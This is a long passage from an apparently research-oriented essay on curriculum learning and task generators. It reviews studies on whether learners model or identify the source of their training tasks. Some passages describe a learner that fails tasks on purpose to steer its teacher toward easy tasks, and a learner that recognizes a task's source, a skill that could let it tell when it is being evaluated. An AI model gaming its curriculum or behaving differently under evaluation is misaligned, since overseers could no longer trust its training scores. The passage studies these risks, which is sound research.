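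Domain randomization had an advantage on the validation tasks because its learner trained on the same ranges of mass and friction. It still did 32% worse on Half-Cheetah than training without disturbance. Getting better at low friction had made the learner worse over the rest of the friction range, which ran from 0.1 to 0.9. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range to 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. This shows that the results of random sampling can depend heavily on the chosen range. It doesn't show a learner benefiting from its knowledge of the sampler, since Vinitsky and colleagues partly blame the failure on the difficulty of optimizing over the first range.

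### What more adversaries cost

Vinitsky and colleagues kept total training constant at about 70 million steps, so each additional adversary left less practice for the others. With three adversaries, each trained for about 23 million steps. With eleven, the most their machines could hold, each trained for just over 6 million. The holdout score on Hopper rose up to three adversaries and then tended to fall. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that learners began to exploit poorly trained adversaries, but they did not establish this. Adding adversaries did not increase running time, because the computer could process them together.

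Their learners also had no memory beyond their own last action, so they could not identify which adversary they faced. A learner with memory might identify its adversary and fit that one, even if training against a population keeps it from expecting any particular adversary in advance. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest adding identification to improve performance on new physics, which makes sense for robustness but would work against a developer who wants the learner not to model its task source.

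They do not claim to know why populations help. A population may approximate the randomized strategy an ideal opponent would use, or it may raise the chance that at least one adversary is strong. They ask whether the benefit of a population would disappear if a single adversary received a random input and could vary its strategy from run to run. In the two-box game it would, because one generator that flips a fair coin leaves the learner as little to exploit as an opposed pair does.

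### How different are language models from each other?

Developers now often use language models to write training problems, and the obvious way to build a population of generators is to use several models. This works only if the patterns in their problems differ in ways that cancel out.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on open-ended requests such as writing a motto or a product description. Each model answered 100 requests 50 times each. A separate program turned every answer into a vector to measure how similar the answers were, with a maximum similarity of 1. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models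 on average. Jiang and colleagues warn that an ensemble of models may not be truly diverse if its members share training data and alignment methods.

A later critique suggests that this effect is smaller but still present. Jiang and colleagues gave a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 as a reference point, but that figure came from unrelated answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the original answers and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. That is about where the range for different models begins. Some convergence remains, since pairs of answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret, given that it would be one with complete separation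 and about 22 with complete mixing.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new data that come closer to the two-box calculation. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Someone who always guessed "river" would therefore be right about four times in five without knowing which model or company the answer came from. Answers on most of the eleven other topics were more varied, so this is close to a worst case.

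Nobody has established how varied human answers would be, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. That matters for judging whether models narrow human culture, but much less for a learner, which can exploit a shared habit whatever its origin. Neither study measured how similar the models' mathematics problems or programs are, however, so the findings on metaphors may not apply to training tasks.

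### How shared origins undo a population

Models from different companies could share habits because they learn from overlapping collections of web text, which may give them similar expectations of what a typical problem looks like. Text written by one model can also end up in another's training data. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and this kind of contamination as possible explanations, but leave the cause open. In the two-box game, these influences correspond to the common origin that gave each generator an 80% chance of favoring the left. Adding a fifth or a tenth model would then average out more of the differences between individual models but leave the shared bias in place.

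Different generators can also produce similar tasks because they share instructions, which the developers control. In R-Zero, one language model, the challenger, writes mathematics problems and a second, the solver, learns to solve them. *R-Diverse* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, reproduces the challenger's instructions. The challenger must write a new competition problem from any field of mathematics, hard enough that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve it, and free of textbook clichés. Ten different models with these instructions would all write competition problems of about the same difficulty. A learner could pick up these shared features from any of the ten models, and the features reflect the designer's purpose more than any model's habits.

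Varying the instructions helps less than it appears to. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for metaphors. The most effective, which cast the model as a poet known for startling images, more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers were spread. Yet the effective number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea did fall from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) similarly found that after post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant), models used varied vocabulary to express the same meaning. Developers who count distinct words or phrases may therefore overestimate how diverse their generators are.

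### Training on problems from several writers

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trained four teachers and four students together. All eight were adapters, small sets of additional weights, on one frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. The teachers wrote short Python programs, and the students had to infer a missing input, output or function, which could be checked by running the code. At each step, the method paired every teacher with one student, favoring pairs of similar skill. Each student made eight attempts at a problem. The teacher's reward was the share of attempts that failed, or zero if all failed, so it was highest when the student solved the problem exactly once. Every ten steps, modified copies of the best teachers and students replaced the worst quarter of each group.

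The comparison system was a single adapter that both wrote and solved the problems. It soon solved nearly all of them because they became trivial. By step 100 it was writing functions that only multiplied a number by three. This resembles the case of the learner that kept its teacher on glass boxes, though nothing suggests that the model aimed for it. The population's problems grew more complex, and its members scored lower in training but higher on outside tests. They averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, compared with 17.3% for the single adapter. Across seven mathematics tests, they averaged 38.2%, compared with 34.1% for the single adapter.

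Most of this benefit does not require a population. A single teacher with a single student avoided the collapse and beat the comparison system on most tests, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the two roles mainly caused the improvement. Training four pairs took 1.31 times as long on the same hardware, but used eight times as many attempts and weight updates in total. All the teachers came from the same base model, so they may have shared many habits. The benchmarks measure skill at programming and mathematics, not whether the students had fitted their teachers.

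Whether a single writer collapses may also depend on the setup. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) studied the same kind of self-questioning and found that the questions became harder over time, but the model's outputs became less varied. They lost variety more slowly when the question writer stayed frozen.

Other studies mix problems from several sources but were not designed to compare the models that write them. *FLAMES* (2025) combined mathematics problems from several data-generation agents, including one that makes problems more complex and one that adds distracting information. Its best small mixture beat all 12 individual agents on two of five tests. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) used 12 models from five developers, but those models wrote answers for an evaluator to judge, not questions for a learner to solve. There seems to be no published experiment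 that trains one learner on questions from one company's model and another on questions from several companies' models, then swaps the question writers as Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries.

Such an experiment would have to control for source quality. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared 27 sources of programming questions and found that models trained on the best source scored 17.2 points higher than models trained on the worst. Adding a weak source for variety could therefore reduce a model's skill by more than the reduction in fitting is worth.

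### Rewarding variety directly

Instead of hoping that generators will differ, developers can reward a generator for tasks that differ from earlier ones. They first need a measure of difference. Two mazes can have very different block positions and still call for the same route, so comparing the settings that produced them can mislead. Li, Varakantham and Li (2023), in *Generalization through Diversity*, compare what the learner does in them. They record the situations the learner encounters and the actions it takes, and calculate how much the record for one maze would have to change to match another (the Wasserstein distance). A new maze counts as diverse if it is far from its nearest neighbor among the stored mazes. The probability of training on a maze is then

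$$P = \rho\, P_D + (1 - \rho)\, P_R$$

where P_D favors diverse mazes, P_R favors mazes with high estimated regret, and ρ sets the balance. On three benchmark problems, Li and colleagues report that diversity alone worked better than regret alone, and that the combination worked best.

This measure compares a maze only with those currently in storage, so a maze can count as diverse even if the learner has practiced the same skills elsewhere. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* proposes a method that compares it with the learner's recent experience as a whole. A statistical model λ, fitted to a moving window of that experience, estimates how likely each situation-action pair x is. The novelty of a task θ is the average surprise over the pairs X_θ that the learner produces in it:

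$$\text{novelty}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|X_\theta|} \sum_{x \in X_\theta} \log p(x \mid \lambda)$$

Adding this score to two leading regret-based methods improved their results on unfamiliar tasks.

Language models that write problems need a similar incentive, because they can reach a target difficulty in uninformative ways. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the example of a challenger that writes a test which passes at random with a fixed probability. The solver then succeeds exactly as often as the challenger's reward requires, and learns nothing. Even without such tricks, the challenger may control difficulty by adjusting a single parameter, without varying anything else. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) argues that such curricula collapse because language, unlike games such as Go, has no external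 rules to establish that a question is hard, so a model can earn its reward without understanding what makes its questions hard.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) therefore gives the challenger a reward with three parts:

$$r(q) = \alpha\, r_{\text{unc}}(q) + \beta\, r_{\text{dis}}(q) - r_{\text{rep}}(q)$$

A question q gets a higher reward if the solvers are uncertain about it and if several versions of the solver disagree on the answer, and a lower one if it repeats other questions. In *J-Zero* (2026), the challenger likewise looks for tasks the solver does badly on while keeping them diverse and valid. This game is adversarial but no longer strictly zero-sum, so von Neumann's limit on what a learner can gain from a perfect model of its teacher does not automatically apply.

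All of these methods aim to improve skills on unfamiliar tasks, and none of the experiments tested whether the learner modeled its source. A teacher that prefers novelty could still be predictable. In the two-box game, a teacher that always uses the location it has used less often lately would balance the boxes, but a learner that kept count could predict it, like the cycling teacher described earlier. Li and colleagues lessen this problem by drawing mazes at random, with higher probabilities for diverse ones, instead of always taking the most diverse. It is unknown how predictable the sequence remains.

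## Does variety teach the learner to tell generators apart?

The biases of two opposed generators cancel only on average. Each generator is still biased, and a learner that can tell which one produced the current task can exploit that bias in full. In the two-box game, let generator i again supply a share w_i of the tasks and put the prize on the left with probability p_i. A learner that always knows the generator gains Σ w_i |p_i − ½| over the even-handed learner. Subtracting the gain from prior fitting leaves the most that source identification can add:

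$$\text{payoff from source identification} \le \sum_i w_i \left| p_i - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| - \left| \sum_i w_i\, p_i - \tfrac{1}{2} \right|$$

For the opposed pair, the possible gain from identification is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, the same amount that prior fitting gained from the left-favoring generator alone. For two generators that favor the left box 90% and 80% of the time, it is 0, because the learner should open the left box whichever generator it faces. If a coin toss decides which box each generator favors, going from one generator to ten lowers the average gain from prior fitting from 0.4 to about 0.1 and raises the possible gain from identification from 0 to about 0.3. The total stays at 0.4, but the learner has to identify the generator to get most of it.

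### How much a clue is worth

Suppose the developers use the opposed generators equally often, and the wording of a task points to the correct generator 75% of the time. If the wording suggests the left-favoring generator L, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(L \mid \text{wording}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 0.75$$

The prize is then on the left with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. With the other wording, it is on the right with the same probability, so a learner that follows the wording succeeds 70% of the time.

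An earlier outcome from the same generator is a better clue. It points to the correct generator 90% of the time, so the same rule gives the success rate of 0.82 from the earlier example.

After one outcome, a learner that also uses the wording still has a success rate of no more than 0.82. When the two clues disagree, the odds are still 3 to 1 in favor of the generator that the outcome indicates, so the wording never changes the learner's choice. After two outcomes, the wording helps if they contradict each other, which raises the average success rate from 0.82 to about 0.86.

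The schedule determines which clues are available to the learner. If the developers draw a new generator for every task, earlier outcomes carry no information about the next one. Clearing the learner's memory after each task has the same effect. Neither step removes clues inside the task itself, so whether the learner can tell generators apart depends largely on how recognizable they are from their tasks alone.

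### Recognizing which model wrote a text

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained a classifier to name the model behind each answer. After training on 10,000 answers per model, the classifier correctly identified the model behind 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. For pairs of models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%. Sun and colleagues then altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each version.

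| Version of the answers | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice accounts for much of the signature, since the classifier is almost as accurate when the words are out of order. But paraphrasing and translation replace the words and lower its accuracy by only a few points, so the content must differ between models too. Passing every task through a single rewriting model would therefore do little to hide which generator wrote it. In the two-box game, a learner that recognizes the generator with probability r succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8r, which is still 0.83 at 91% recognition. Summarizing hides more, but a summary may leave out details that the learner needs to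 solve the task.

Related models are harder to tell apart. Accuracy in distinguishing four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing, and accuracy in distinguishing one model's answers under different sampling settings was barely above chance. Using closely related generators would therefore make them harder to recognize, but they probably share more tendencies, which would make prior fitting useful again.

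A population of different language models may leave both payoffs in place. Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies often give similar answers, and those answers can still be recognizable by their style. A learner could absorb the shared habits into its weights and use the style to predict the rest. Models also differ in more than style. *Machine individuality* (2026) analyzed how ten models rated words on 14 scales. Consensus between models explained the largest share of the variation, 32.1%, but each model also had its own pattern. A model's deviations from the consensus on other scales were the best predictor of its deviation on a given scale.

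Sun and colleagues trained their classifier with labels, which a learner would not have. But a learner doesn't need to know which model wrote a task. It only has to learn from rewards that tasks in a certain style tend to have a certain kind of solution. It is unknown whether learners do pick this up from training tasks. The texts in these experiments were answers to chat prompts, not tasks.

Sun and colleagues showed that models take on the style of their training texts. They fine-tuned one copy of a base model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. This prior fitting of style occurred without any reward for recognizing the source.

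### Learners that infer who they are playing against

The clearest evidence that variety produces inference comes from games between learners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds. Each player scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the other player loses 1.

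Each learner played half of its games against another learner and half against a simple opponent with a random but fixed strategy. This strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learners had memory but received no label for the opponent, so they could only work out its strategy from its moves.

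A learner trained only on the simple opponents adapted to each new one within a single game and settled on the best response to it. Weis and colleagues call this an in-context best response. Learners trained on the full mixture of opponents ended up cooperating with each other. Early in that training, they already treated opponents differently, mostly defecting against simple opponents that did not reward cooperation and drawing other learners toward cooperating.

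Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in three steps. A player that adapts within a game can be extorted, because an opponent can choose its moves so that adapting means cooperating on unfair terms. When they trained a new learner against a frozen adaptive one, the new learner learned to extort it. When two of these extorting learners played each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation, and training reinforced it. With one of the two training methods, learners in this last experiment sometimes returned to defection.

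Two further experiments each changed one part of the training, and both ended in mutual defection. In the first, the learners trained only against another learner, without the simple opponents. In the second, they kept the full mixture of opponents but received a description of the opponent at the start of every game. Neither setup gave the learners a reason to develop the ability to infer what kind of opponent they faced.

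This complicates concealment, and it fits Ortega and colleagues' observation that hiding a generator's identity forces a network to infer it. A developer who varies the generators and hides which one is in use sets up similar conditions.

Variety had a similar effect in Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two players prepare soup. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) tested learners with partners they had never met. Learners with memory delivered 9.43 soups per episode if they had trained with partners of varied skill, and 5.8 if they had trained with one partner. Learners without memory delivered 1.08.

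In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) try to produce this kind of inference. They treat each partner's behavior as a separate task and train a transformer to predict the best response from a record of past games. They pick the situation for each prediction independently of that record, so the transformer cannot just continue the sequence and has to work out the partner's habits. The transformer adapted to unfamiliar partners within a few games and did better than learners that relied on a varied population alone.

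### From co-players to task generators

A co-player affects the score in every round, while many generators act only once, before the task begins, so understanding a co-player probably brings a larger and more immediate reward. The simple opponents also had no goals, so a learner that estimated their five numbers learned only frequencies and nothing about purposes. The closest parallel to a co-player is a teacher that reacts to the learner during training. In that parallel, extortion corresponds to influence on the source, since one side exploits the other's adaptation.

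Weis and colleagues also measured cooperation, which is an indirect sign of inference. For one of the two training methods, removing the simple opponents also meant replacing the learners' pretraining games, so that comparison changed two things at once.

Language models often fail to identify a strategy when simply asked to. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven model configurations, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, records of 100 to 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and asked which strategies from a list the players were using. Strategies that depended on earlier rounds were generally harder to identify than those that played each move at a fixed frequency, and longer records often made the answers worse. A standard statistical method that chose from the same list was right every time, so the records contained enough evidence to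 identify the strategies.

However, a model can use a strategy it fails to name. Several models that named the wrong strategy still followed the correct rule more often than chance when they continued the game. These models had also not trained on the game, unlike the learners of Weis and colleagues. The results suggest that a learner will not use every clue it is given, but that reward over many games can teach it to.

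### When there are too many generators to remember

To identify a familiar generator, a learner has to remember what each one does. This gets harder with more generators, so enough variety might push the learner toward a method that doesn't require remembering each one. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how much variety this takes.

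Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression. In each sequence, a hidden vector w of eight weights determines the answers, y = wᵀx plus noise, and the network predicts each answer from up to 15 earlier examples. Before training, the researchers drew M vectors from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centered on zero, and every training sequence used one of those M. Each vector acts like a generator with fixed behavior. The reference distribution is the full Gaussian.

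Two ideal estimators served as yardsticks. The first is optimal for the M training vectors. It takes an average of them, weighted by how well each one fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{list}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i / 2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i / 2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j \left( y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j \right)^2$$

Here E_i is the squared error of vector i on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. The second is ridge regression, which is optimal for the full Gaussian and makes no use of the list:

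$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = \left( X^\top X + \sigma^2 I \right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where X and y collect the examples and I is the identity matrix. Suppose there is only one weight, the list contains 1 and 3, and the true value is 1.8. After many examples, the list estimator settles on 1, the nearest value it knows, while ridge regression approaches 1.8.

With up to about 64 vectors, the trained network matched the list estimator, predicting well for vectors seen in training and poorly for new ones. With more vectors, it moved toward ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located the turning point by training on more sequences per vector. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ vectors (16,384 and 32,768), more training brought the network closer to the list estimator. Above it, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the list estimator would still have had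 a better training score.

The threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² vectors for a smaller network, and making that network deeper or wider raised it. Widening the larger network did not change it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also worsened performance. The threshold rose roughly in proportion to vector length, to about 2¹⁶ for vectors of 32 weights. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) similarly found that transformers matched a list-based estimator when there were few tasks and beat it when there were many.

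### Does the effect last?

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a trade-off between score and complexity. After N training steps on M tasks, the log-odds that a network relies on the list are

$$\eta(N, M) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(M) - C(M)$$

where ΔL is the advantage in training loss from knowing the list, C is a penalty for the complexity of storing it, and α and γ are constants fitted to the data. ΔL is close to what the payoff from knowing the source means here. It shrinks as the list comes to resemble the distribution behind it, while C grows with the length of the list. The formula fitted networks closely in three settings: regression, classification and guessing the contents of urns.

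Since the first term grows with N, a network that starts with the general method can switch to the list later. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this switch and found that the time before it happens grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. In the urn setting, they saw networks drift slowly toward the list even with very many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues had concluded that training above the threshold only leads away from it. If so, variety would only delay source identification, unless ΔL becomes so small that switching to the list gains almost nothing. Wider networks also behaved as if the complexity penalty were lower, so larger models may need more variety for the same effect.

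Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from varying numbers of random processes, each with its own probabilities for moving between ten states. Below about 94 processes, the network learned to identify which process had produced the sequence and retrieve its probabilities from the weights. Above that number, it first learned to count what had followed each state earlier in the sequence, a method that works for any process. With more training, it could still switch to identification. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this switch stops occurring at about 7,000 processes, but they extrapolated the limit from how the delay before the switch grows with the number of processes, and they caution that the limit is hard to detect directly.

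They also showed that the network uses its identification of the process to make predictions. While it read a sequence from one process, they replaced its internal summary with the summary from another, and its predictions followed the second process. Identification also needs a shorter sequence than counting does, so it helps most at the start of a context, when the network has little other information.

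These thresholds are far larger than the generator populations in use. Vinitsky and colleagues trained with at most eleven adversaries, and the studies that mix language models used a dozen or so. The thresholds do not transfer directly, because a regression vector is much simpler than a language model's habits and so easier to store. But the gap is wide enough that a large learner can probably remember a handful of generators. A program that draws new settings for each generator could supply far more generators.

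Variety can also reduce performance on the training tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) increased the number of training tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the number of prompts fixed. This improved results on new tasks both for a kernel learner, which works with fixed features, and for a learner that adapts its features. The kernel learner became less accurate on the training tasks, but the main effect on the other learner was the improvement on new tasks.

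### Less source modeling, or more general source modeling?

Above the threshold, the network stops tracking the list and behaves as if it were using the distribution that produced the list. Measured by payoff, this is less source modeling, because ridge regression is the best policy for the reference distribution. A network that imitates it scores about J_ref and misses the rest of the available training score.

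But the network has still learned something about its source. Ridge regression depends on the weights centering on zero and on how widely they spread, and the network could not have learned either from a single prompt. When Raventós and colleagues drew the weight vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the networks learned the estimator that is optimal for that distribution. They learned about the process that creates generators rather than about individual generators.

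This is harmless in the regression experiments because they define that process as the reference distribution. Developers can rarely arrange such a match. In the earlier example where each generator had an 80% chance of favoring the left box, a learner trained on thousands of generators might remember none of them and still expect the prize on the left 74% of the time. More variety would only make its estimate of the shared bias more accurate.

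Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, analyzed this in a simplified transformer on linear regression. They let the training vectors vary more in some directions than in others, and tested the model on vectors whose pattern of variation could differ. When the two patterns matched well, training on more tasks reduced the test error. When they matched badly, more tasks could increase it. Their measure of how well the patterns matched also predicted the results of ordinary transformers. Whether variety helps therefore depends on how closely the process that produces the generators matches the reference distribution.

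None of these networks modeled a designer, since a Gaussian distribution has no purposes. But patterns shared by every generator are the ones most likely to come from the person who built them. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that networks are biased toward simple explanations. If so, and if the designer's purpose is a shorter summary of thousands of generators than a list of them, variety could cause a learner to model the designer. This is a conjecture that no experiment seems to have tested.

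### Telling the learner which generator it faces

Developers could disclose the generator instead of concealing it. In the two-box game, a learner with a reliable label scores 0.9 from the first task, while a learner without one only approaches that score over a long run of tasks. Disclosure therefore removes the reward for inferring the generator, but it raises the training score a learner can get by exploiting it.

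Whether this is a good trade depends on the developers' main concern. If they want training scores to reflect ability on the reference distribution, disclosure makes the scores a worse measure of it. If they are more concerned about the learner developing a general skill of working out who is behind a task, which it might also use to recognize evaluations, disclosure could help. A learner that looks up a label practices that skill less than one that searches for clues. It is unclear what a learner trained with labels would do once they are removed.

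Gibson and colleagues found that feeding the identity of the current process directly into the network raised the number of processes at which it first used the general method about tenfold. They attribute this to competition between a circuit that identifies the process and one that carries out the general method. The circuit that predicts better early in training receives more weight and more of the learning signal, and the label gives the identification circuit an early advantage. Slowing down the circuit for the general method also raised this threshold about twofold. A developer who discloses the generator may therefore need many more generators to stop the learner from memorizing them.

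The label in Weis and colleagues' experiment listed the opponent's probability of each move in every situation, so the learner had nothing left to infer. A name alone would have been of little use, because the opponents were random and hardly ever repeated. Developers could describe a fixed sampler just as completely. For a teacher, they would have to disclose its rule for choosing tasks, and for a human designer no complete description exists. A partial account of the designer's purposes would give the learner a start on the model that developers wanted to keep it from building.

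Balancing each generator separately avoids the choice between hiding and disclosing. If a program randomly swaps the two boxes after the generator has placed the prize, every p_i becomes 0.5, and knowing which generator placed the prize doesn't help the learner find it. Flipping mazes at random likewise removes any preference for one side. This works only for features that have a known opposite. Flipping a maze doesn't change how many dead ends it has, so a generator's tendency to avoid them remains.

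## What does mixing in randomly drawn tasks achieve, and what does it cost?

Mixing random tasks into a curriculum lowers the payoff from modeling the task source roughly in proportion to their share. Suppose a share r of the two-box tasks comes from a fair coin and the rest from the generator that favors the left box 90% of the time. The prize is then on the left with probability 0.5r + 0.9(1 − r), so a learner that always opens the left box gains

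$$\text{payoff}(r) = 0.4\,(1 - r)$$

over the even-handed learner. With half the tasks random, the payoff is still 0.2. It reaches zero only when every task is random.

The same rule holds for teachers that react to the learner. Against the teacher that puts the prize in whichever box the learner left closed, the learner gains 0.5(1 − r) by alternating between the boxes. A learner that misses a prize on purpose to stay with the glass boxes gains 0.15(1 − r), if the teacher ignores the random tasks when it picks the next block.

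Random tasks do more to slow the learner in identifying the source. In the earlier example, two opposed generators are each used for a long run of tasks. If half the tasks are random, each generator's favored box holds the prize 70% of the time instead of 90%, and a prize on the left multiplies the odds of the left-favoring generator by 7/3 instead of 9. Ten typical tasks then put the odds at about 30 to one in favor of the correct generator, compared with 43 million to one without random tasks. The learner will still identify the generator over a long run, but it will miss part of the remaining gain if the run is short.

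All these figures assume that the random tasks come from the reference distribution, not from a range the developers chose. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, objects to pure randomization partly because it requires arbitrary assumptions about how tasks are distributed.

### Where random tasks enter training

Most adaptive methods already draw random tasks, but often only as candidates for the teacher to choose from. Prioritized level replay, one of the most widely used methods, keeps a store of tasks that looked useful. In its robust version, the program replays a stored task with probability p, and the learner trains on it. Otherwise the program draws a new random task, which the learner attempts without any update to its weights. The program estimates the learner's regret from that attempt and stores the task if the estimate is high enough. It replays stored tasks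 with probabilities

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1 - \rho)\, P_S + \rho\, P_C$$

where P_S favors tasks with high estimated regret, P_C favors tasks whose estimates are old, and ρ sets the balance.

The original version also trains on the new random tasks, but the robust version doesn't, so random tasks don't dilute its training data. Suppose a learner always opens the left box, and the program draws 1,000 candidate tasks, using a fair coin to place the prize in each. The regret is 0 on the 500 or so tasks with the prize on the left and 1 on the rest. The teacher stores only the tasks with regret 1, so every training task has the prize on the right, even though the candidates were balanced.

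*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced sampling for learnability, which can train on both selected and random tasks. By default, the program draws 5,000 random tasks after every 50 training updates. The current policy attempts them, and the program stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on the task. Half of each training batch comes from the store, and the other half consists of fresh random tasks, which dilute the curriculum. After tuning the method, however, Rutherford and colleagues trained on no fresh random tasks in three of their four test settings and kept the half share only for mazes.

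Mitsides and colleagues come closer to mixing in randomly drawn tasks. In their Craftax experiments, they take 20% of every training update from the unmodified game, to keep the learner from drifting away from the environment it is meant to master. In the two-box game, a share of 20% would lower the payoff from 0.4 to 0.32. The Craftax learner also receives a code for the goals of each level, so it can probably tell the generated worlds from the real game, and could then keep a separate set of habits for each.

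Scoring random tasks separately affects how the learner can influence its task source. The learner's attempts at new tasks help decide what it trains on later but don't count toward its training score, so failing them on purpose would not lower that score. But reinforcement learning strengthens actions in the attempts it learns from, and has no direct way to teach the learner to fail the others deliberately. No experiment seems to have examined which effect matters more.

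### Why only hidden features mislead

An adaptive curriculum necessarily presents some kinds of task more often than they occur in the reference distribution. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this mismatch curriculum-induced covariate shift and show that it harms an ideal learner only under certain conditions.

Let τ be everything the learner has seen and done so far in a task, θ the task's settings, and P̄(θ) the probability of those settings in the reference distribution. The expected score of a policy π from this point on is

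$$\bar V(\pi \mid \tau) \propto \sum_{\theta} \bar P(\theta)\, P(\tau \mid \theta)\, V(\pi \mid \tau, \theta)$$

where V(π | τ, θ) is the expected score if the settings are θ. A curriculum replaces P̄(θ) with probabilities of its own. If the learner's history is compatible with only one θ, the sum has a single term, and changing that term's probability does not change which policy is best. If several settings remain possible, the curriculum's probabilities can make a different policy look best. The shift is therefore harmful only when it affects hidden parameters, features that the learner cannot determine before it must act. The argument also assumes that the curriculum includes every kind of task in the reference distribution at least occasionally.

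A generator might put a prize in the left of two boxes 99% of the time. If the boxes are glass, this bias does no harm, because the learner can see where the prize is and take it. If they are opaque, the bias teaches the learner to open the left box. Prior fitting and source identification are useful to the learner only if they help it guess something it cannot see.

A learner can influence its task source without influencing the hidden parameters. The learner that kept its teacher on glass boxes gained 0.15 per task, even though a fair coin toss decided the contents of the opaque ones. Correcting the distribution of hidden parameters would therefore not have removed that gain.

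### Apples and bananas

Jiang and colleagues first tested their analysis on a game in which the learner crosses up to eight rooms, kicks open the locked doors between them and finally eats an apple or a banana. Only one of the two fruits is correct in each level, and nothing in the level indicates which. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. In the reference distribution, the apple is correct with probability 0.7, so for a learner that reaches the last room,

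$$\text{always apple: } 0.7 \times 3 = 2.1, \qquad \text{always banana: } 0.3 \times 10 = 3.0$$

The learner should therefore eat the banana, even though it is usually wrong. The apple would be the better choice if it were correct more than 10/13 of the time (about 77%).

A regret-seeking teacher easily crosses that threshold. When the learner always eats bananas, its regret is 3 in apple levels and 0 in banana levels, so the teacher presents apple levels. Once those exceed 77% of the curriculum, the apple becomes the better choice and the learner switches to it. Its regret in banana levels then rises to 10, so the teacher returns to banana levels. Jiang and colleagues observed large swings of this kind with robust prioritized level replay.

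After 200 million steps, the learner trained with robust prioritized level replay had the worst results of the three methods. Domain randomization leveled off at a return of about 1.0. It used the right probabilities for the fruit but didn't build up gradually to levels with many rooms. The third method, which the researchers call naive grounding, let the teacher choose the rooms while a random draw with probability 0.7 chose the fruit. Its learner solved levels with more rooms and settled on the banana whenever it reached the end. The advantage was smaller when the researchers set the apple's probability further from 77%, probably because the teacher then had to shift the curriculum more to change which fruit was the better choice.

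The swings also let a learner earn more by modeling the teacher. Suppose the curriculum alternates between equally long phases of apple levels and banana levels. A learner that always eats bananas earns 0 in the apple phase and 10 in the banana phase, an average of 5. A learner that tracks the phases earns 3 and 10, an average of 6.5. Naive grounding removes this gain of 1.5, because the teacher's current phase then reveals nothing about the fruit.

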